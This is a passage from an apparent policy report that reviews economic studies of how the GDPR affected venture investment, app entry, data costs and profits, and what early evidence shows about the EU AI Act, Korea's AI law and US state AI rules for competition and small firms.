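If compliance is a fixed cost of entering a market, the GDPR should have hurt new and small firms most, and the damage should have lasted. People who blame legal uncertainty expect the damage to peak around the May 2018 deadline and fade once regulators clarify the rules. Those who attribute large companies' lead to money and distribution expect the law to add little to the disadvantages smaller firms already had, such as Europe's shortage of venture capital. Critics of regulatory capture expect the biggest platforms to decide what smaller firms must do to comply.

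Economists have tested these expectations with records of investment deals, app stores, cloud storage and company accounts. Johnson notes in his review that these researchers, like those who studied websites, have struggled to find a suitable control group outside the GDPR's reach. He concludes that most studies, though not all, have found harm to firms.

### Venture funding

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology start-ups from July 2017 to September 2018. They used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their funding, and counted deals and dollars per week in each US state and each of 24 EU countries. They used difference-in-differences, which in their case amounts to this equation:

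investment = place effect + industry effect + week effect + economic conditions + β × GDPR

The place effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as California having more start-ups than Portugal. The week effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, such as a quiet August. "GDPR" equals 1 for European countries after 25 May 2018 and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in Europe that the other terms don't explain. The method assumes that Europe and the US would have followed matching trends without GDPR, and Jia and colleagues found no sign that the two had diverged before the spring of 2018.

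After GDPR's compliance deadline, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the US, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 per cent. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a different standard formula gives a 9.1 per cent fall in deals. The data end four months after the deadline.

The version published in 2021, which Jia and colleagues renamed *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, added a comparison with the rest of the world. It follows deals for almost a year after the deadline, according to INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Investment in Europe still fell relative to both comparison groups, most of all for ventures that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

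The fall after the EU adopted the law in 2016 was much smaller than the fall after the 2018 deadline. The text was the same on both dates, so its length and difficulty alone can't explain the timing. In 2018, regulators became able to impose fines and the large platforms announced their own rules. Jia and colleagues note that shortly before the deadline, Google issued new consent requirements for developers and Apple reportedly removed apps that shared users' locations. This fits the critics' expectation that platforms would set the terms, although the platforms were also responding to the threat of fines.

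The results by age of firm, from the 2018 version, are less tidy than the entry-fee argument predicts.

| Age of firm | Change in number of deals | Change in size of average deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | −19.0% | −27.1% |
| 3–6 years | No clear change | −31.4% |
| 6–9 years | No clear change | −77.3% |
| Over 9 years | −29.5% | No clear change |

The youngest firms did badly, but the number of deals fell most for the oldest firms. Jia and colleagues emphasise the youngest group because it depends most on early investors and tends to create the most jobs. They estimate that these firms lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs. The range is wide because Crunchbase reports employee numbers only in broad bands. The estimate also assumes that jobs fall in proportion to investment.

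### Whether the money left or moved

A difference-in-differences estimate can mislead if the law also affects the comparison group. Europe loses ten deals in each of the invented cases below, but the estimates range from 5 to 20.

| What investors do | Europe | United States | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel ten European deals | 100 → 90 | 100 → 100 | −10 |
| Move ten deals from Europe to the US | 100 → 90 | 100 → 110 | −20 |
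| Cancel ten deals in Europe and five in the US | 100 → 90 | 100 → 95 | −5 |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened. The later comparison with the rest of the world helps a little. If investors had only moved money from Europe to the US, European investment should still have fallen relative to other regions, but by less than it fell relative to the US. A fall relative to both therefore suggests that Europe did lose investment, but doesn't show where the money went.

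American investors matter here because Europe has little venture capital of its own. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the US, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) studied American investors using data on deals from 2014 to 2019.

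The study used a triple-difference design, which adds a comparison between data-heavy industries and others. If deals fell from 100 to 75 in data-heavy European industries and from 100 to 95 in other European industries, the gap would be 20. If data-heavy US industries also gained 5 more deals than other US industries over the same period, the triple difference would be 25. The extra comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups alike, such as worries about Brexit.

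Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the exposed European industries, relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone, and the lead investors in completed rounds were closer to the start-ups they funded. Some of the fall may therefore come from American funds that added a European partner, for example to handle privacy questions, but invested as much as before.

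Whether investment is cancelled or relocated matters for competition. A European founder who can't raise money loses in both cases. But if the investor backs a similar company in Boston that then sells in Europe, established companies still face a new competitor. None of these studies measures whether established companies gained market share.

### Apps that closed and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available rose from 2.1 million in July 2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about a third during 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

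Google publishes no full list of apps, so Janßen and colleagues found new ones by following the store's suggestions of "similar apps". They found only 44 per cent of new apps in the quarter of launch. Recent apps were therefore more likely to be missing, which could be mistaken for a fall in entry. To avoid this, they compared groups of apps found within the same time after launch, such as two quarters.

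In their explanation, a developer compares an app's expected revenue with the cost of building it. The GDPR raises the cost and may reduce the revenue, so fewer apps are worth building. The developer of an existing app has already paid to build it and needs to earn back only the cost of making it compliant. The apps that close should therefore be those with very few users, and their loss should matter little to consumers.

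The apps that never launch matter more if nobody can predict which will succeed. Suppose developers launch 100 apps and ten become popular. If developers could foresee success, a law that deterred 47 launches would eliminate only failures, and users would still get the ten hits. If success were pure luck, the law would also eliminate about five of the hits. Janßen and colleagues found a pattern close to the second case, in which the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

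They then estimated a model of how users choose between apps, with the number of ratings an app received as a stand-in for use. In the long run, lower entry would reduce total use by 30.6 per cent and consumer surplus, the difference between what apps are worth to users and what they cost, by 32 per cent. These estimates account for users switching to similar apps but not for the value of better privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the law, though that partly continued an earlier trend.

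Researchers at the University of Oxford replied that the study has no control group and does not account for a major clean-up of apps by Google. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it later removed those that did not meet it. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Oxford researchers think these removals, not the GDPR, explain most of the fall in the number of apps.

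Their daily figures are persuasive. The decline began at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR deadline, when 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. That looks more like a company deleting apps than thousands of developers making separate decisions. Another half a million apps were gone by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for a few weeks and began falling again six days before the deadline.

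Apple's store is a useful comparison because its developers faced the GDPR but not Google's clean-up. The number of apps there stayed flat between the first two quarters of 2018 and fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third, a drop of about 3 per cent. The GDPR's effect on Google's store could still have been larger. Apple charges developers $99 a year, which pushes out abandoned apps, while Google charges $25 once, so Google's store probably contained many more apps that nobody would pay to update for any reason.

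The objection is weaker against the fall in new apps. In separate figures that Janßen and colleagues obtained for Apple, entry also fell by about half, from around 200,000 apps a quarter in mid-2017. Google's stricter reviews can't explain the fall at Apple. The consumer loss of 32 per cent comes from the fall in entry, so it doesn't depend on what caused the closures in 2018.

But entry on both platforms had begun to fall before the deadline. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, since an app launched in 2017 would earn much of its revenue after May 2018. A maturing market could produce the same pattern, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. The Oxford researchers add that Europe produced less than 18 per cent of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a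 European law halved entry worldwide.

Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence that some apps were withdrawn because of the law. One in seven developers said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Asked about the challenges of compliance, 85 per cent named administrative burdens and 48 per cent additional costs. The survey reached only developers still in business and relied on their own explanations, but the share of developers who reported removing an app is far below the third of apps that disappeared.

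Uncertainty about the law also played a part. In the survey, 36 per cent said they did not know the law's details, and one developer had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. A developer with one small app has little reason to pay a lawyer to find out what the law requires.

### The price of data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; results revised February 2026) estimates part of what the GDPR costs firms that keep operating, which closures and funding deals don't show. It uses the records of a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms that used only European data centres with American firms in the same industry that used only American ones. Excluding multinationals gave the study a cleaner control group than most GDPR research has.

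Two years after the deadline, European firms stored 25.7 per cent less data than comparable American firms and did 15.4 per cent less computing. The difference in storage could reflect slower growth rather than deletion. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the storage gap was about 13 per cent in the first year and doubled in the second. By contrast, most of the rise in concentration among web vendors had reversed by the end of 2018. The gap was similar for start-ups alone and for firms that used a single cloud provider, so it probably doesn't come from firms moving data elsewhere.

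Demirer and colleagues then worked out how much dearer data must have become for firms to behave this way:

1. Before the GDPR, cloud prices varied between data centres and over time. The way firms responded shows how readily they replace data with computing. The answer is not very readily: when data becomes 10 per cent dearer relative to computing, a firm uses only 3 to 4 per cent more computing for each unit of data.
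2. After the GDPR, European firms used more computing per unit of data than prices and American trends would explain.
3. The hidden price rise is the one that would have produced that shift. If computing per unit of data rose by 8.4 per cent for no other reason, and the responsiveness is 0.4, the effective price of data rose by about 22 per cent.

The average estimate is 22.4 per cent. This covers costs that grow with the amount of data, such as security, handling requests to delete records, and the expected cost of a breach. It may also reflect an exaggerated fear of fines, because a firm that overestimates the risk of a fine will store less data too.

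Data makes up only 23 per cent of what these firms spend on storing and processing information, so the cost of information rose by 3.9 per cent on average. Total costs rose less because information is a small part of total spending. In software, information accounts for about 11.8 per cent of production costs and its cost rose by 5.3 per cent, which raised total costs by 0.62 per cent. Total costs rose by 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. Across the EU, the added costs still total €18.1 billion a year.

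The price of data rose by 28.6 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms, and the increase shrank steadily with firm size to about 14 per cent for the largest fifth. A cost that grows with use can therefore favour large firms too, because firms do not all pay the same per unit. Larger firms may have better tools and staff for handling each request.

The disadvantage is nevertheless small. If the same pattern holds within software, production costs rose by about 0.8 per cent for the smallest firms and 0.4 per cent for the largest. For a small company that spends €1 million a year, the difference is about €4,000.

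This low figure is weak evidence against the entry-fee argument because it leaves out fixed costs. The method can't detect the cost of a data protection officer, for example, because that cost doesn't affect how much data a firm stores. The estimates also cover only firms that used the cloud both before and after the deadline, so they exclude any that closed. Individual estimates are also imprecise. About 15 per cent of firms appear to have found data cheaper after the GDPR, which Demirer and colleagues attribute mostly to noise.

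Surveys cited in the paper put the total cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If those figures are right, large companies paid about 40 times as much, so the cost rose with company size. But $1.7 million can hardly be typical of a ten-person company.

The 2024 version also compares countries where businesses considered regulators strict with countries where they considered them lenient. After two years, storage had fallen by 4 percentage points more in the strict countries, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The text of the GDPR is the same in every EU country, so any real difference would reflect enforcement, not the law's complexity.

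### Profits of small and large technology firms

Newspapers and trade publications often say that the GDPR cut the profits of small technology firms much more than those of large ones. Tech Monitor, for example, reported a fall of 4.6 per cent for large IT firms and about 12 per cent for small ones. The research behind these figures, by Chen, Frey and Presidente at the University of Oxford, changed considerably before publication.

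*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), compared companies in 61 countries according to how much their industry sold to the EU. A Brazilian software firm whose industry sells a lot to the EU should lose more from the GDPR than a similar firm whose industry sells little there. Exposed firms' profits fell by 8 per cent after 2018 and their sales by 2 per cent. Profits at small technology firms fell by almost twice the average. The 4.6 per cent fall reported in the press for large technology companies was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

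The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), uses stricter methods. It measures only sales to European consumers, because the GDPR protects personal data, and it excludes European companies from the main analysis so that events such as Brexit don't distort the results. Across all industries, the effect on profits and sales is no longer clear. Among technology firms, profits fell by 2.1 per cent for each standard deviation of extra exposure to European consumers, and sales did not change.

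The difference between small and large firms also became less certain. It disappears when Frey and Presidente define size by sales. When they use the number of employees, the estimated fall is about 2 percentage points larger for small firms. When they use total assets, the fall is statistically significant only for small firms. They still write in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burdens, but they advise caution because their data over-represent large, old and productive firms. The sample also consists only of companies with patents, which few new start-ups have.

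Frey and Presidente don't claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall, since exposure to Europe may correlate with other factors they did not measure. But they found no similar effect in mining or manufacturing, where the law should matter less.

The effect on profits faded about a year after enforcement began, which is consistent with firms having paid a one-off cost. But the evidence that it faded is weak, because 2019 has about half as many observations as earlier years. Even if the effect did fade, a company founded in 2020 still had to pay for compliant systems that established firms already had.

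### Compliance costs and lost revenue

The GDPR could discourage new firms by making them spend money on compliance and by making personal data harder to use for advertising, which reduced what some products could earn. Only the compliance costs are the kind of barrier to entry that critics of AI laws describe.

Compliance costs and weaker advertising can together stop a product that would survive either one alone. Suppose a developer expects an app to earn €10,000 and cost €8,000 to build. Compliance adds €1,500 to the cost, and weaker advertising cuts revenue by €1,000. The app would still make a profit of €500 with the compliance cost alone, or €1,000 with the lost revenue alone. With both it would lose €500, so the developer never builds it. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of lost apps alone how much each effect contributed.

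Lost revenue probably mattered a lot for apps, which earned just over two-thirds of their income from advertising. In the German survey, 38 per cent of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, as did almost all who sold data to others. Janßen and colleagues also found that apps launched after the GDPR had more users on average. They took this as a sign of higher development costs, but their model predicts the same result if revenue per user falls.

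Companies with other sources of income show a different pattern. Frey and Presidente found that for each standard deviation of exposure to GDPR, technology firms' one-off expenses rose by more than a fifth and their wage bills by about a tenth, while their sales did not fall. This suggests that compliance raised their costs.

Quan (2023), in *Tracing Out International Data Flow*, did find lost revenue, with the EU's share of sales at data-intensive American firms falling by 8 per cent. The two results may be compatible. If a firm made a fifth of its sales in Europe, an 8 per cent fall in that share would reduce its total sales by only about 2 per cent, which could be hard to see in company accounts. European users' experience, as measured by app ratings, also worsened by 6 per cent, so some of the lost sales may reflect worse products.

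The evidence on compliance costs is the part of the GDPR research more relevant to AI rules. A company that sells hiring software by subscription doesn't depend on advertising, and the AI Act's documentation and testing duties don't stop it from charging customers. The halving of new apps therefore probably overstates how much a similar compliance cost would reduce entry into that market. But complying with the AI Act would probably cost more. The Commission's 2021 study estimated that a ten-person company starting from nothing would pay at least €177,000 in its first year, far more than an app developer with a few thousand users could have spent on privacy paperwork and stayed in business.

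## Measured effects of AI rules so far

If complex AI rules impose a fixed cost that deters new companies, fewer AI companies should have started in Europe than in comparable places since the EU began to regulate, and established companies should have become more valuable. People who attribute incumbents' dominance to chip prices and control of distribution expect little change, because those advantages existed before the rules. Those who blame regulatory uncertainty expect it to harm new companies early, while the text is unfinished and the deadlines keep changing. Critics of regulatory capture expect investors to favour the largest companies when legislators announce new rules.

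The few studies that test these expectations mostly examine the EU's AI Act around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. The Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025, so these studies measure how people reacted to a law they expected.

### Share prices in April 2021

Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, studied how the proposal affected the value of companies. They used an event study, which in its simplest form works like this:

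1. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market. Suppose they rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent.
2. On the day of the news, the market rises 0.5 per cent, so the shares should rise 0.6 per cent.
3. They actually rise 0.9 per cent. The researcher attributes the extra 0.3 per cent, called the abnormal return, to the news.
4. The researcher then looks for traits that the companies with high abnormal returns have in common.

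Companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and also hired AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for companies whose EU presence was stable and concentrated, and for those with compliance experience. Chen, Wang and Zhou call this advantage "jurisdictional capital", because experience of EU regulation helps a company cope with new EU rules.

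This is the best evidence so far that investors expected the AI Act to favour some established companies. A company with lawyers and procedures for EU rules has already paid part of the fixed cost, the same advantage that made incumbents safer in the earlier model of entry.

The advantage came from experience, so a medium-sized European firm may have an advantage over a huge foreign one. Neither company size nor lobbying explained the effect. The usual entry-fee argument, by contrast, relies on large companies spreading a fixed cost over more revenue.

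Event studies also need share prices, so the comparison leaves out unlisted start-ups. Investors may have expected a German manufacturer to do better than an American rival with few European customers, without expecting either to be safer from newcomers. They may also have expected the law to make customers more willing to buy AI, which would benefit companies already selling in Europe.

Chen, Wang and Zhou also found that companies with a deep EU presence that were expanding in AI later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had less presence there. That is closer to a competitive gain, but a company's EU share of its own revenue is not its share of the EU market. Suppose a company's EU sales grow from €20 million to €30 million while its sales elsewhere stay at €80 million. The EU share of its revenue rises from 20 to 27 per cent, but if the whole EU market also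 grew by half, the company's share of that market has not changed.

The choice of date is also imperfect because a draft leaked about a week before the official proposal, so some investors may have reacted earlier. The 2021 proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later, so the share prices can't be used to judge investors' views of the duties on frontier developers. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which allows a second test. If investors valued a head start in compliance, the same companies should have lost some of their gain when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but nobody appears to have checked.

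### Other evidence from the stock market

Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements that companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index made between 2015 and 2024. The announcing company's shares lost an average of 0.176 per cent over three days, or about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. Share returns were not clearly better or worse for announcements that referred to EU rules such as the AI Act. This is weak evidence that investors were indifferent to the Act, because no announcement in the first six years of the period could have mentioned it and companies choose what to put in their announcements.

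Investors reacted much more strongly when a regulator took a product away. Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks from 31 March 2023. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of research by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. The order was simple and very strict, so complexity can't explain the loss. It hit the leading chatbot, and the companies that lost value were ones that stood to benefit from using such tools. A rule can therefore be expensive for business without protecting an incumbent developer.

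### New AI companies

Counting new companies tests the entry-fee argument more directly. A master's thesis from December 2025 did this with records of over 55,000 AI start-ups from Crunchbase, the database Jia and colleagues used to study the GDPR. It compared the EU with the US from 2005 to 2023 using difference-in-differences. After April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the US. The result held in several checks, including one that added the rest of the world. The thesis attributes the fall to uncertainty and expected compliance costs.

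The period includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a boom in AI start-ups. American founders were closer to the leading developers and to most of the venture capital. If the number of new AI companies rose from 300 to 450 a year in the EU and from 600 to 1,200 in the US, a difference-in-differences estimate would be that the proposal reduced the number of new EU companies by 25 per cent, even if no founder had given up because of the law. The method can separate the effect of the proposal from that of the boom only if the boom would have been equally strong on both continents without the proposal.

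Crunchbase could also exaggerate the fall. Many start-ups appear in such databases only once they raise money, often years after founding. If European start-ups raise money later than American ones, a count that ends in 2023 will miss more of the European ones.

The timing fits the uncertainty argument better than the entry-fee argument, because there was nothing to comply with in 2021. It is also surprising, because Jia and colleagues found that venture deals fell much less after the EU adopted the GDPR than after its compliance deadline, and in April 2021 the AI Act had only been proposed. The proposal could still have had a large effect if founders were more worried about AI rules than they had been about data protection. Otherwise, the American boom is the more likely explanation.

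### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about EU rules. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patenting in the relevant technology before and after a key date for each of three sets of rules: the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the AI Act. The last two columns include only patents with applicants from at least two countries or inventors from at least three, which they treat as a sign of quality.

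| Rules and technology | Periods compared | EU | US | Rest of the world | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Green Deal: green technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% | +20.5% | +8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

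European patenting did not fall in any of the three cases. European AI patenting grew faster than American AI patenting, though slightly more slowly than AI patenting in the rest of the world.

The AI comparison is the weakest of the three because it sets a five-year average against a single year, 2021. In a fast-growing field, the last year is far above the average of the years before it. Steady annual growth of 28 per cent would produce the EU's 98 per cent increase, and 23 per cent would produce the American 79 per cent. Applications could therefore have been growing faster in the EU all along, and the proposal could have made no difference. Many of the applications filed in 2021 must also describe research companies had done before April.

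Tomić and Dragičević tried to account for the trend by building a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the US, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that matched the EU's record before 2021. The real EU's share of core AI patents was then 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic one's. But when they applied the same method to 11 other countries, the EU ranked only seventh of the 12, so the gain could easily be chance. They acknowledge that one year of data is too little for stronger claims.

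The Act came with subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips. EU spending and regulation rose so closely together that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects, and they attribute the AI results to the two combined. Subsidies could therefore have hidden some harm caused by the rules. The GDPR had no matching subsidies, so they treat it as the cleanest test of regulation alone. But they measured its effect on patents in computer security and cryptography, technologies that a privacy law gives companies a reason to buy. A better test would cover technologies that depend on personal data, such as targeted advertising.

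Patents are also a poor measure of entry. Suppose 100 firms file ten patents each, and a costly law drives out half of them. If the 50 survivors file 25 each, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,250 while the number of competitors halves. Tomić and Dragičević describe a way this could happen. Firms that face fixed compliance costs concentrate on patents valuable enough to justify the expense and file fewer of the less valuable ones. The study's quality filter makes the problem worse, since a company with offices in three countries is far more likely to pass it than a start-up whose engineers all work in one office.

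### The 2 per cent figure

The EU spent about 2.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2021–23, and the US about 3.6 per cent. Tomić and Dragičević also used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much of this long-running gap six factors could explain. People who doubt that regulation holds Europe back may be tempted to cite the result.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
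|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% (range: −4.0 to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to about 155 per cent because the factors overlap, so regulation's 1.7 per cent is not a portion of a 100 per cent total. Even the top of the estimate's range is small, which is consistent with the view that money and markets matter more than rules.

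The estimate has little to do with AI law. Its measure of regulation is an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that scores general barriers to competition such as licensing rules and state control of companies. The data end before the AI Act entered into force. Fragmented capital markets, the factor with the largest share at 51 per cent, also arise partly from differences between national laws on bankruptcy, tax and investment, so a critic of regulatory patchworks could attribute some of that share to regulation. Research spending may be high even in a very concentrated market, so a perfect estimate would still not show whether regulation entrenches incumbents.

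### Medical AI

Healthcare AI companies should be among the first to notice new rules, because they already need a regulator's approval to sell many of their products. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared six years of patent filings, venture funding and approvals of AI-enabled medical devices from before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except in the OECD's data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

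The Act probably adds least in medicine, because device makers already have quality management systems, the largest cost in the Commission's 2021 study. The result may not hold for a start-up that sells hiring software and has never dealt with a regulator.

The EU's new regulation on medical devices also began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so researchers would have struggled to tell which law was responsible for any fall in approvals. Approvals did not clearly fall, which is mildly reassuring about both laws, although six years of data on a small sector could easily hide a modest decline. Counting approvals also has the same weakness as counting patents, because ten approvals for one company count as much as one each for ten companies.

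### Funding and what companies report

AI investment has not recovered in the EU as it has in the US. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that EU investment in 2025 had not risen above its 2021 level. Private AI investment in the US rose from about $109 billion in 2024 to about $286 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. European funding stalled in the years after the AI Act was proposed, which is consistent with the Act deterring investment. But 2021 was an exceptional year for venture capital everywhere, and much of the American money went to a few frontier developers that had no European equivalent of similar size.

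Funding totals also mostly reflect a few very large deals, which made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. At that rate, if investors put €10 billion into AI in a year, only €2.7 billion would go to everyone else. Small start-ups could lose a third of that funding, or €0.9 billion, and a single extra €1 billion deal would still raise the total.

Surveys come closer to measuring the effects on small firms. In February 2026 the App Association (ACT), a lobby group, found that 58 per cent of developers surveyed in the EU and UK reported launch delays because of regulation, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. Firms estimated their own average losses at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. The AI Act can't account for most of these delays, because few of its duties applied by then and the UK has no such law. Developers in both places do have to comply with data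 protection law and app store rules.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, for references to the Act. It covered 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes. Model developers who cite the Act mostly do so to document their own models, while people who build applications on the platform make tools and resources about the regulation. The study recommends documentation templates and clearer guidance on whom the Act covers, which suggests that some developers can't tell whether it applies to them. The search would miss developers who complied without mentioning the law or decided not to publish a model.

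### South Korea and the US states

South Korea has gone further than the EU in bringing a general AI law into force. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law supports the industry and imposes duties on safety, transparency and "high-impact" AI. No study appears to have measured its effect on competition.

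The existing evidence is about how prepared companies were for AI rules. Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up organisation, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before Korea's AI law took effect, and 98 per cent had no system for complying with it. The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) reports that 48.5 per cent were unfamiliar with the law and unprepared, and another 48.5 per cent knew about it but were ill-prepared. The survey did not cover large companies, so it can't show that start-ups were less prepared. Being unprepared also had few immediate consequences for the start-ups, because the government will impose no fines for at least a year, according to Sea and Job.

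Korea provides some support for the uncertainty argument. Ten months after its law took effect, companies were still confused about which systems count as high-impact, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Critics also complained that the law is unclear about who has which duties. 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a study group had begun to draft amendments, so a start-up that builds a compliance system now may have to rebuild it next year.

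In the US, researchers have studied the content of state AI bills more than their consequences. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, used a language model, with human checks, to classify bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures' database. They found that 61.7 per cent would regulate AI, while one in four would only set up task forces, studies or reports. Comparing the number of bills in each state with its number of start-ups would therefore include many bills that place no requirements on companies.

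California's SB 53 is the only state law on frontier models in force, and its main duties cover only a handful of companies. Difference-in-differences hardly works for measuring its effects, because those companies sell the same models in every state and there is no similar group that the law doesn't cover.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Most of the AI rules that could entrench incumbents have not taken effect, including the AI Act's high-risk duties and the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models for only four months.

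The GDPR's timeline gives a sense of how early this evidence is. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and regulators began enforcing it in May 2018. A GDPR study covering as much time after the proposal as the master's thesis covered for the AI Act would have ended in autumn 2014 and missed the fall in venture deals, the disappearance of apps and the rise in concentration among web vendors.

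Postponing the high-risk rules has made their effects even harder to measure. Economists need a date that separates "before" from "after", and these rules have several: the proposal, the Act's entry into force, the abandoned deadline of August 2026 and the new one. Some companies will have spent money on compliance in 2025, and others will wait until late 2027. If researchers choose one date, spending before it will blur the comparison.

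Comparing companies in the EU with companies elsewhere, such as the US, will understate the EU AI Act's effect if the companies outside the EU also bear its costs. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are in the US than in any other non-EU country.

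Small numbers of product launches also make effects hard to detect. Suppose 200 companies a year launch hiring software in the EU and 200 in the US, both before and after the deadline. By chance alone, each of the four counts will vary by about 14, the square root of 200. Difference-in-differences combines all four, so its result will vary by about 28. Researchers usually accept an effect as real only if it is at least about twice that size, or 55 launches. A law that deterred a tenth of new companies, or 20 launches, would go unnoticed. Detecting a one-tenth fall would take about 1,500 launches in each region, both before and after the deadline, and few categories of AI software are that large.

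A better test would compare hiring software, which the Act treats as high-risk, with similar business software that isn't, such as tools that plan shifts without evaluating workers. Making this comparison both inside and outside the EU would remove the effect of a general AI boom, provided the boom affected both kinds of software equally. Researchers would also need each supplier's market share, because the number of new companies can fall without the remaining ones becoming more entrenched. Nobody regularly publishes market shares for hiring software. If the high-risk duties start on time, the first useful figures would come in 2028. Concentration among web vendors rose, fell back and rose again in the three years after the GDPR deadline, so judging whether entrenchment lasts would probably have to wait until about 2030.

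## Size thresholds, exemptions and automated compliance

If compliance costs keep small firms out of the market, legislators should be able to avoid most of the harm to competition by exempting those firms. People who attribute incumbents' lead to chips and distribution expect exemptions from frontier-model rules to change little, because few small firms train such models. Those who blame uncertainty about the rules expect exemptions to help only where a firm can cheaply tell whether it qualifies. Critics of regulatory capture expect large companies to influence where the thresholds are set, or to profit by selling small firms the means to comply.

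### Where the limits lie

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models applies regardless of how much the developer earns.

Colorado's 2024 AI law exempted deployers, such as employers and landlords, from some duties if they had fewer than 50 employees. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced that law, has no size threshold.

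| Rules | Limit | What a small firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Freedom from the main duties |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP, whatever the revenue | No relief above the limit |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Staff numbers plus turnover or assets | The same duties in a lighter form |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Fewer than 50 employees | Fewer duties, for deployers only |
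| Colorado, 2026 | None | No relief |

Small firms in Colorado lost less than this suggests. The old exemption covered small customers that used a hiring tool, not start-ups that sold one. It mainly spared those customers a risk management programme and impact assessments, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the new law drops both for everyone. A restaurant with 30 staff that uses hiring software must still tell applicants about it, explain a rejection within 30 days and keep records for three years. It must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". This lets the duty vary with a firm's means, but the firm has to guess by how much.

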